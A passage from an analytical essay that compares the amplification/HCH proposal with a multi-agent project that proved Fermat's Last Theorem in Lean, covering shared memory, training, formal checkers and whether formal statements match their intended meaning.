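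Shared files and notes matter least for the comparison, because strong HCH already lets copies use pointers and a common memory. The failed early attempts at Fermat suggest that a team badly needs such a memory for a job this size, but they don't show that identical copies can't use one well.

Longer sessions are a bigger departure because they let an agent build up experience. Nobody has reported a version of the Fermat project that used a fresh copy for each statement. Such a version might work, because the statements contain so much of the necessary context. It would probably waste more effort, and it would show how much the agents gained from longer sessions.

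Training is another difference. In amplification, every answer a model learns to imitate is based on a person's judgment. Developers also train current models by trial and error, rewarding whatever leads to a good result. This can teach a model skills that nobody demonstrated or can explain. If part of the agents' mathematical ability came from such training, the Fermat proof is not evidence that imitating a tree would have produced the same ability.

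The outside checker makes the comparison weakest of all. Suppose the Fermat team had relied on reviewers who made sure that each of the 29,511 theorems was right with a probability of 99.99 percent. The chance that all of them were right would be

0.9999<sup>29,511</sup> ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percent. Because Lean checks every step, a faulty proof costs the team some time but doesn't make the final result wrong.

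Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 percent of formally proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. People on Prove2Me therefore check a project's main goal, definitions and milestones before the agents start. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the goal fits on one line and the team could compare it with the version in Lean's standard library. Checking a contract against a business owner's wishes is harder, because the wishes take more than one line to state and no program can confirm that the contract meets them.

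The checker also takes the place of reasoning that an overseer can follow, which was meant to be the basis for trusting amplification. Anthropic published the Fermat proof without the agents' comments and states in the documentation that nobody has refereed it as mathematics. People can still rely on the result because Lean and a second, independent checker accepted all 13 million lines. No such checker exists for economic policy, one of the tasks for which Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification.
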